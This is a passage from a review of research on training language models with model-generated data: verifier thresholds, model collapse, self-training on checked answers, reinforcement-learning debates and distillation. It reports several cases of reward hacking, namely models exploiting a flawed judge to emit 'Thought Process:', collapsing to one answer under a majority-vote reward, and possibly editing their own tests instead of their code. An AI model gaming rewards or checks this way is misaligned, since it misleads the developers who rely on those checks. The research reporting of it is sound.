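In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues measured these separately on a task with exact answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to compute eigenvalues, the five numbers that describe how a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix stretches space. The training set had 200,000 matrices with their true eigenvalues. They counted an answer as correct if its errors added up to less than 1% of the eigenvalues' total size.

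When the model wrote the most probable token at each step, it was right in 20.2% of cases. The researchers then used beam search to get up to 50 candidate answers per matrix:

| Candidates per matrix | At least one is correct | The model's preferred candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

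So the model could often produce a correct answer, but its probabilities didn't reliably show which answer was correct. Searching harder for probable answers made the result slightly worse. A verifier needs to supply much less information than a solver here, because picking one of 50 candidates takes under six bits, while writing out five numbers to three digits takes roughly 50 bits.

Feng and colleagues also trained new models on a million generated examples, this time counting answers with errors of up to 2% as correct. By that standard, the original model was right 66.9% of the time. A new model trained on the original model's unselected answers reached only 60.5%, but one trained on the best of 50 candidates for each matrix reached 84%. Training on the same selected data lowered a better model's accuracy from 93% to 87%, probably because about a tenth of the selected answers were still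 wrong.

### The selection threshold

Feng and colleagues proved a condition for selection to work in a simpler setting, where every question has two possible labels. The generator gives the wrong label with probability p. The verifier keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, and a simple classifier trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes as good as any classifier can be if

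p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Above this threshold, it learns the exact opposite of the truth.

The condition requires right answers to outnumber wrong ones after selection. A share (1 − p)φ of all the answers is right and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. The first share is larger exactly when p is below the threshold. With two labels and enough examples, the classifier learns whichever label is more common.

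Suppose the generator gets 60% of its answers wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the right answers (φ = 0.9) and 30% of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.3). Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier keeps 360 of the 400 right ones and 180 of the 600 wrong ones, so 67% of the kept answers are right. Training succeeds because the generator's error rate of 0.6 is below the threshold of 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9) = 0.75. Without selection, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5 and training fails.

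The theorem assumes infinite data, binary labels and a verifier that judges each example independently. It also treats the generator's mistakes much like random noise, which is the most doubtful assumption. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a generator with a 40% error rate can produce a perfect successor without any selection. Real models make mistakes in patterns, and the next model can learn those patterns. In the eigenvalue task with the 2% tolerance, the generator was wrong only a third of the time, well below the 50% threshold for unselected data, but its successor was still worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the theorem on similar grounds.

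The threshold works better for ranking verifiers. Feng and colleagues, again using the 1% tolerance, tested verifiers that kept every correct set of eigenvalues and let through a fixed share of the wrong ones. Without selection, a model trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, was still worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy, and for verifiers between these two extremes, accuracy rose with the threshold.

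The new models overtook the generator at a threshold of about 0.65, where the verifier let through 54% of wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts, but that rate was about 80%. By the same arithmetic as above, only a third of the kept answers were right at this threshold, which is too few to train a perfect model but enough to train one that beats a generator that was right a fifth of the time.

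More data can make a weak verifier less useful. In a simulation with simple classifiers, training on about 10,000 examples chosen by a weak verifier gave better results than training on more. Extra data reduces random error, which dominates when there are few examples, but it doesn't remove the verifier's own bias, which makes up most of the error when there are many.

### A stronger model that selected worse

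Most writing tasks have no exact answer, so Feng and colleagues also tried selection on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored summaries by Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human one. Then they trained new copies of Llama-2 on summaries chosen in four ways:

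- at random
- by an oracle, which kept the summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores
- by the generator itself, which kept the summaries it found most predictable (those with the lowest perplexity)
- by a fine-tuned Llama-3 model, which also kept the ones it found most predictable

With random selection, the new model did worse than the generator when trained on the same amount of data and nearly matched it when trained on more. Selection by the oracle worked best, and a model trained on the eighth of the summaries it scored highest beat one trained on all the human summaries. But the oracle needed a human summary of every article to compute its scores, so it couldn't replace the human writers.

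Surprisingly, self-selection beat the generator, while selection by Llama-3 was about as good as random, even though Llama-3 was a better summariser than Llama-2. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's preferences were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's summaries, while self-selection favoured examples that were easy to learn from. Their theory allows for this because φ and ψ describe how a verifier treats a particular generator's output, not how well it does the task itself. The researchers could estimate the threshold for each selector before training, and ranking the selectors by these estimates gave the correct order.

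The researchers measured only how predictable the text was to Llama-3, not whether the model would rate a summary as good, and a dull or badly chosen summary can be very predictable. The result therefore doesn't mean that stronger models are generally worse judges.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, did ask models for judgements, and found that stronger verifiers were better at improving a given generator's output. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. In terms of φ and ψ, for a model that is right with probability a, it is

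gap = a(1 − a)(φ − ψ) / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ)

In the example above, filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 67%, so the gap is 27 percentage points. The gap is positive only if the verifier keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. It is zero if the model is never right, because there are no right answers to keep.

Song and colleagues mainly studied models that judge their own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each mathematics problem and had the same model rate them. Very small models and Llama-2-7B gained nothing from this with nearly every rating method. For the other models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, at least with the more reliable rating methods.

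The task mattered as much as the size of the model. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is easy in principle, only the largest models could improve their results. Qwen-2-72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised this to 26%. Smaller models apparently lacked the reasoning needed to check a grid. On trivia questions, filtering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can't check a fact it doesn't know.

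In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a correct fact before they could recall it. With little training the models could do neither, and with enough training most could do both. Real facts followed a similar pattern. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

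If these rates held for the model's own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. They probably don't hold, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model is more likely to accept a mistake it made itself. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, the case that matters for self-training.

A model can also fail to recognize that an answer is outdated. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training text with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Such a model would let outdated answers through if used as a verifier.

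### What a model can gain from judging itself

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept the limit set by the data-processing inequality but show that a model can still make its existing knowledge easier to access, which they call sharpening. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable complete answer. Developers can sample many answers and train the model on the one with the highest total probability, which can teach it to give that answer directly.

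This works only if the model produces the preferred answer often enough for sampling to find it. For long texts, that answer can be so improbable that finding it would take an impractical number of samples. Huang and colleagues prove that no method based only on sampling and scoring can avoid this problem in general.

Whether the preferred answers are better depends on the task. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat writing the most probable token at each step. In the eigenvalue experiment, the same kind of choice lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 19.2%. More training on those choices would only have raised the probability the model assigned to them.

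A model that reasons about an answer before rating it can judge better than one that only compares probabilities, because it does new computation. It may find an arithmetic mistake that it would otherwise have repeated. But when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models had approved, the benefit of this selection fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, for both large and small models. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many attempts at a problem fell. The models had probably rejected some rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

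Self-selection of news summaries worked for another reason. In the eigenvalue task, the model chose among several answers to the same question, while in the summary task it chose which articles to learn from, and most of them were not in its original training set. The new human-written articles added information that the model's judgement could not have supplied. A model judging itself therefore adds information about the world only when it also receives something from outside, such as new text, a test result or a measurement.

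### Outside answers that are mostly wrong

No verifier can select an answer that the model never gives. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, show that a poor outside source can fill this hole. Their loop works on a fixed list of questions:

1. The current model writes several answers to each question.
2. A perfect checker keeps the correct ones.
3. Questions without a correct answer go to an outside source, and at least a fraction β of its answers are correct. Nobody checks these answers before adding them to the training data.
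4. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

They prove that the model eventually answers almost every question correctly for any β above zero. With β = 5%, their formula guarantees 99% accuracy after about 150 rounds, with high probability. The outside source only has to add a correct answer to the training data once. The next model then produces that answer some of the time, the checker accepts it, and its share of the data grows. In each round, only the remaining hard questions go to the outside source, much as boosting, an older machine-learning method, concentrates on examples that earlier models got wrong.

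The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the checker never errs, the model can fit its training data exactly, and the outside source keeps its success rate even when only the hardest questions are left. It also covers only questions on the list, not new ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a perfect checker could, in theory, do just as well by applying it directly to the outside answers. They argue that this would be harder in practice because an automatic checker may not be able to handle human answers, and people would solve fewer and fewer of the remaining questions without a better model to help them.

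They tested the loop with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |
| Five rounds on its own answers, unselected | 15.3% |
| Five rounds on its own correct answers only | 37.1% |
| The same, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% |
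| The same, plus outside answers to the problems it got wrong | 44.6% |

The original Gemma model produced the "outside" answers in extra attempts at the problems, and the researchers used the answer key to choose among those answers. The improvement therefore came from the key and the extra attempts, not from a more knowledgeable source. STaR and similar training loops use essentially the same method of keeping only correct answers. On programming problems, all the methods that selected answers again beat training on unselected ones, but adding outside answers made little difference on new problems.

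### Where repeated selection leads

A verifier's mistakes matter more when developers use it again and again. Suppose each new model reproduces the kept data exactly. Every round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by φ/ψ:

odds after k rounds = ((1 − p)/p) × (φ/ψ)^k

With the numbers used earlier, accuracy goes from 40% to 67%, 86% and 95% in three rounds. If ψ is larger than φ, accuracy falls towards zero. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derive the same boundary for reinforcement learning, where training makes accepted answers more probable and rejected ones less so. In their model, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as φ is larger than ψ. Their experiments on Python programming showed the predicted switch from improvement to decline. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates of a programming checker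 from 5% to 30% lowered the best score only from 0.892 to 0.869, although each figure comes from a single run.

The formula is too optimistic if a verifier always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right and the verifier keeps 90% of those. One answer in a thousand is an empty response, which the verifier always keeps. Each round multiplies the ratio of empty responses to right answers by 1/0.9, so empty responses outnumber right answers after 57 rounds, even if the verifier rejects all other wrong answers.

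*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that their structure matters more than their rate. In one experiment it describes, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 86% when the checker made no errors. In another, a language model judge tended to approve any response that opened like a piece of reasoning. Eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

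Verifiers also err in different directions. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones on average, often because of formatting. Program tests tend to accept wrong solutions because they don't cover every case. A language model used as a verifier on one set of mathematics problems accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones, which would put the selection threshold at 0.71.

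These rates change as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. A developer who measures φ and ψ only at the start of training may therefore overestimate how long the verifier will remain useful.

Yi and colleagues studied a verifier that is slightly wrong in a consistent direction. Their generator estimates the coefficients of a linear formula. The verifier has a somewhat inaccurate version of the formula and accepts data points that roughly agree with it. As the amount of accepted data grows, the generator's estimates converge to the verifier's coefficients, regardless of the true ones. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence to the same coefficients.

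A generator trained with a biased verifier can improve for many rounds before it gets worse. Suppose the generator's estimate starts 1 unit too high, the verifier's is 0.3 too low, and each round moves the generator's estimate a fifth of the remaining distance toward the verifier's. After seven rounds, the generator's error is only about 0.03, but it then grows toward 0.3. The final model is better than the first but worse than the one from round seven, and a developer without independent test data wouldn't know when to stop.

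Experiments by Yi and colleagues fit the theory, though less neatly. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own best images, selected by a verifier trained on 60,000 real ones. The generator's FID, the image-error score, improved to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The generator therefore gained much of what the verifier had learned from the real images through yes-or-no decisions alone. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

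Repeated selection narrows the output even when the verifier is right about quality. If the verifier keeps one kind of good answer 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, the ratio of the first to the second grows about tenfold over 20 rounds. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting by several standards can prevent this under certain conditions. The model then settles into a stable mixture of the outputs that those standards favour.

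Several verifiers can also catch more mistakes than one. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three kinds of self-check, the gap for Qwen-2-72B on school mathematics rose from 2.5 percentage points with the best single check to 3.7. But adding verifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading language models used as judges, whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

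## Self-training on checked answers

In a few fields, developers can check a model's work easily and almost without error. School math problems come with answer keys, programs can be tested by running them, and proof checkers verify every step of a formal proof. Developers can therefore have a model write several solutions to each problem, train it on the ones that pass the check, and repeat the process with the improved model.

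These checks usually clear the selection threshold easily, so the supply of suitable problems more often limits the loop. A problem provides training data only if the model solves it at least once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 32 attempts have a 28% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If the model already solves a problem every time, more training on it adds little.

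### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They showed it about ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each training question, and kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the answer key. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" reports that improvement ends once the model stops solving new training problems, because the model learns nothing from problems it fails. To address this, the method gives the model the right answer to a failed problem as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to that answer, and then removes the hint from the training example.

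| Task | GPT-J with worked examples | Fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR, no hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this method nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The gain per round was clearest on addition problems. With hints, a single round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model correctly solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. Without hints, the model had to master each length before it made progress on the next.

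On the word problems, the loop stalled early. After 36 rounds without hints, the training set covered only 25% of the available problems, and ten more rounds with hints raised this to 28.7%. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't begin to improve this way even on addition.

Solutions with bad reasoning also passed the answer check, because a random guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature to get more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

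In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a similar method, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. They had the models attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and each programming problem 64 times, then kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set.

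Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest, which reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. In programming, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points, but nearly all of that came from the first round, and a second made the results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were overfitting to that small set.

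Repeating the loop helped somewhat in mathematics. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, which was lower than the result of two or three ordinary rounds.

Training on the model's own solutions also gave higher accuracy than training on human-written solutions to the same questions, in a comparison using about 5,000 mathematics questions with one solution to each. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to how it already writes. The "beyond" in their title applies only to the solutions, since people wrote the problems, the answer key and the program tests.

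### Code with and without execution

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on model-written code with and without a check. Smaller Llama 3 models improved significantly when Meta trained them on code from a larger, more capable model. But in initial experiments, training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own code didn't help and could make it worse.

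Meta then added feedback from running the code. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, solved them, and wrote tests for its solutions. Software checked the syntax and ran the tests. If anything failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it try again. Only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million, went into the training set. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision. Meta repeated the procedure over several rounds and reports that the model improved after each.

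This contrast fits the idea that a model needs an external signal to learn from its own output, but it is weak evidence for how much the signal contributed. Meta gives no scores for either version, and the new procedure added revised solutions as well as a filter. The model also wrote the tests, and after a failure it could change the test instead of the code. A pass therefore showed that the code ran and gave the results that the model's own tests specified.

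Most developers now do this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually and uses failures as well as successes. In the most common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Its weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two out of eight solutions pass, those two get a weight of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes solutions with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

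### Formal proofs

Formal mathematics has the strictest check. In a language such as Lean, people write theorems and proofs as code, and a small trusted program accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in *Nature* in January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometric deduction. To produce training data, the researchers generated about a billion random diagrams. The engine derived everything it could about each diagram and traced every result back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs needed a point or line that the result didn't mention. The language model learned to suggest these extra constructions, because the engine can't invent them and finding them is often the hard part of an olympiad problem. The final dataset had 100 million examples, of which about 9 million included an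 extra construction.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 14 for its deduction engine alone. Its training data contained no human proofs, though people wrote the deduction rules and translated the test problems into its formal language. This isn't strictly self-training, because the language model learned from the engine's proofs rather than its own.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, learns from its own proofs. It started as a language model pretrained on human-written code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned on human-written proofs in Lean. Another model translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, producing many versions of each and tens of millions of formal statements in total. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the proofs that Lean accepted became training data. Faulty translations did little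 harm at this stage because they were usually still precise statements to prove or disprove.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof by hand, since Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for the whole competition. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on those before solving the original. Like AlphaZero, it learned by searching for solutions that could be checked against the rules, but it depended on people for its starting knowledge and for most of its problems.

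### Models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write the problems as well as solve them. Every problem involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

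The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program and records the output, so the model can pose a problem without knowing the answer. Python rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

The model also gets a reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, except that a problem it never solves earns zero. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems the model very rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. As a result, the model might waste effort on problems it solves only by luck.

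Although the models trained only on these code puzzles, they improved in mathematics too:

| Starting model | Coding average, before and after | Mathematics average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

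The 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across both fields was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. In mathematics alone, three of the comparable models scored higher, averaging between 41.6 and 45.8. The "zero data" claim applies only to this stage of training, since the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human involvement, even when it relies on outside verifiers. Absolute Zero fits this definition, but it isn't the closed loop that the collapse theorems describe, because it relies on Python to check which answers are right.

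Developers can also make new problems from old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that solving one depends on solving another. Training on pairs of joined problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The answers can still be checked, and developers can make the problems harder without anyone writing new ones.

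### New ability or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

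Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of getting at least one correct answer rises from 16% to 48%. With 256 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they started from did better with many. On one set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256).

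They also draw the stronger conclusion that all the trained models' lines of reasoning are already present in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker. Part of it is that solutions to two competition problems were highly predictable to the base model. But predictable text can still be extremely unlikely to come up. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but the chance of getting it is practically zero.

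Another objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a solution only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter language model graded the reasoning, though the researchers checked its reliability by hand.

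Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. But the crossover isn't universal, since Singh and colleagues found that the trained PaLM 2 model was better than the original at every number of attempts they tried.

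The clearest evidence of new ability comes from problems the base model apparently can't solve at all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old Flash game, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after training.

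Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here because every attempt got the same reward of zero. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which trained the model until it occasionally produced full solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

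The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, though it may not have been zero. For a developer with a limited budget, the difference between such a low rate and zero hardly matters.

Better reliability can also give a model new abilities when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on sub-tasks it can solve lets it produce longer solutions that it didn't produce before.

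Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much preparation a model needs to combine skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations if the model had already learned the component skills. The advantage persisted even at 512 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a small model learned to use arithmetic patterns that the researchers had removed from its training problems. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew the component skills improved from training on combined problems only if it had already seen some worked examples of combinations.

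Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and changing the first one. All three could perform each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even in 64 attempts. Qu then trained the models by reinforcement learning, either immediately or after showing them some combined examples. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

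| Combined examples seen first | Before: 1 attempt | Before: 64 attempts | After: 1 attempt | After: 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

With 100 examples, training more than doubled the share of problems that the model could solve in 64 attempts, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve. With 300 examples, that share had little room to rise. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, improved without any combined examples, going from 0% to 47.6% of problems solved in one attempt. Qu found that before training, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for the training to work.

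Qu concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities without saying what the model could do beforehand. This seems right, although the experiments used toy tasks and very small models. If a model already solves most problems occasionally, training mainly makes it solve them reliably. If it solves very few, training can extend the range of problems it can solve. If it solves none, training needs partial credit, easier problems or worked examples to get started.

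*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained model's text with its base model's. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of it.

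This suggests that the base model had most of the necessary skills but often took the wrong direction. The change could still be substantial, because an early token affects everything that follows. A method that only favoured the base model's more probable answers brought no consistent gain on these problems, so training had done more than make those answers even more probable.

Even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model, this would not establish the ceiling claim, because a base model's limit isn't the same as a human limit. A model that finds a new proof once in a thousand attempts can already go beyond what people have proved, if something identifies the successful attempt.

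### Lost variety and self-grading

Training on successful answers tends to make a model's answers more alike. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 16 answers from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, while 16 from the trained model had 3.2. This makes extra attempts less useful. In Qu's experiment with 100 combined examples, 64 attempts solved hardly more problems than one did, because the trained model solved each problem either nearly every time or not at all.

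Sampling more randomly doesn't fully restore what was lost. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Higher accuracy doesn't have to cause this loss, however. The mixed system of Zhang and colleagues was almost as accurate as the trained model with one attempt, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, versus the trained model's 61.4%. It has to run both models for every token, so it is more useful as a test than as a product.

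A strict filter can also remove the most useful problems. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade code examples for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with perfect scores. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Meta fixed this by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

A model that judges its own answers can also learn to earn high rewards without being right. In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key, rewarding each answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's other answers. At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers, because the majority was often right. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward stayed high. The easiest way for a model to earn this reward is to give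 the same answer to every question. Python can't be exploited in this way, since it computes the correct output independently of the model's answers.

### Where checks are cheap

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, program tests, satisfied constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores among the signals that developers can use. These cover much of mathematics and programming, as well as puzzles and some engineering problems. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the restriction to such tasks as fundamental to the method, and *SARL* (2026) calls it a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. These fields include essay writing, business strategy and advice to patients. Laboratory experiments provide a reliable external signal, but getting it can take weeks and cost a lot of money.

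This would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. There is good evidence that they transfer between neighbouring fields. Training on Absolute Zero's code puzzles raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's mathematics average by 15.2 points. Two other code-trained models that started from the same coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so Absolute Zero's advantage is large. Zhao and colleagues' comparison makes it look larger still, because they use the average gain of 0.65 points across other code-trained models, most of which started from a model that was already much better at mathematics.

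Singh and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on a Hungarian school-leaving exam, and it beat every other model in their comparison except GPT-4. It also did slightly better than the original model on a varied set of reasoning tasks when it wrote out its reasoning, and they found no major decline on any of the tasks.

Transfer is weaker when a problem requires a different idea. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on harder versions of the task and on combinations of familiar features, but poorly when a special starting condition required a new approach.

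All of these tests have answer keys or marking schemes. To test models on advice or strategy, researchers would first need a reliable way to grade the answers. Developers who want to train models directly on such tasks lack one too.

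## Distillation from one model to another

Self-training on checked answers does not help if a model never solves the problem. A small model (the student) can still learn through distillation from a larger model (the teacher) that does solve it. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, gave the US Senate a broad definition of distillation that covers any use of one model's outputs to train a different model.

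### What the student learns from

If developers have full access to the teacher, the student can learn from its probabilities. At each position in a text, they adjust the student to reduce

−Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. If developers have only the teacher's text, they use −log p_S(v) for the one token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many draws, this is the same loss, and the best student is again an exact copy of the teacher. But each draw carries much less information. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 1%, the full probabilities show this at once, while estimating it from samples to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 draws. Training on full probabilities therefore avoids much of the sampling error that makes rare outcomes disappear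 in the collapse loop.

Companies that sell access to a model typically don't give out its probabilities, so outsiders have to train their own models on its text. That text may include only the answers, or also reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while a trace of several thousand tokens shows how to reach it.

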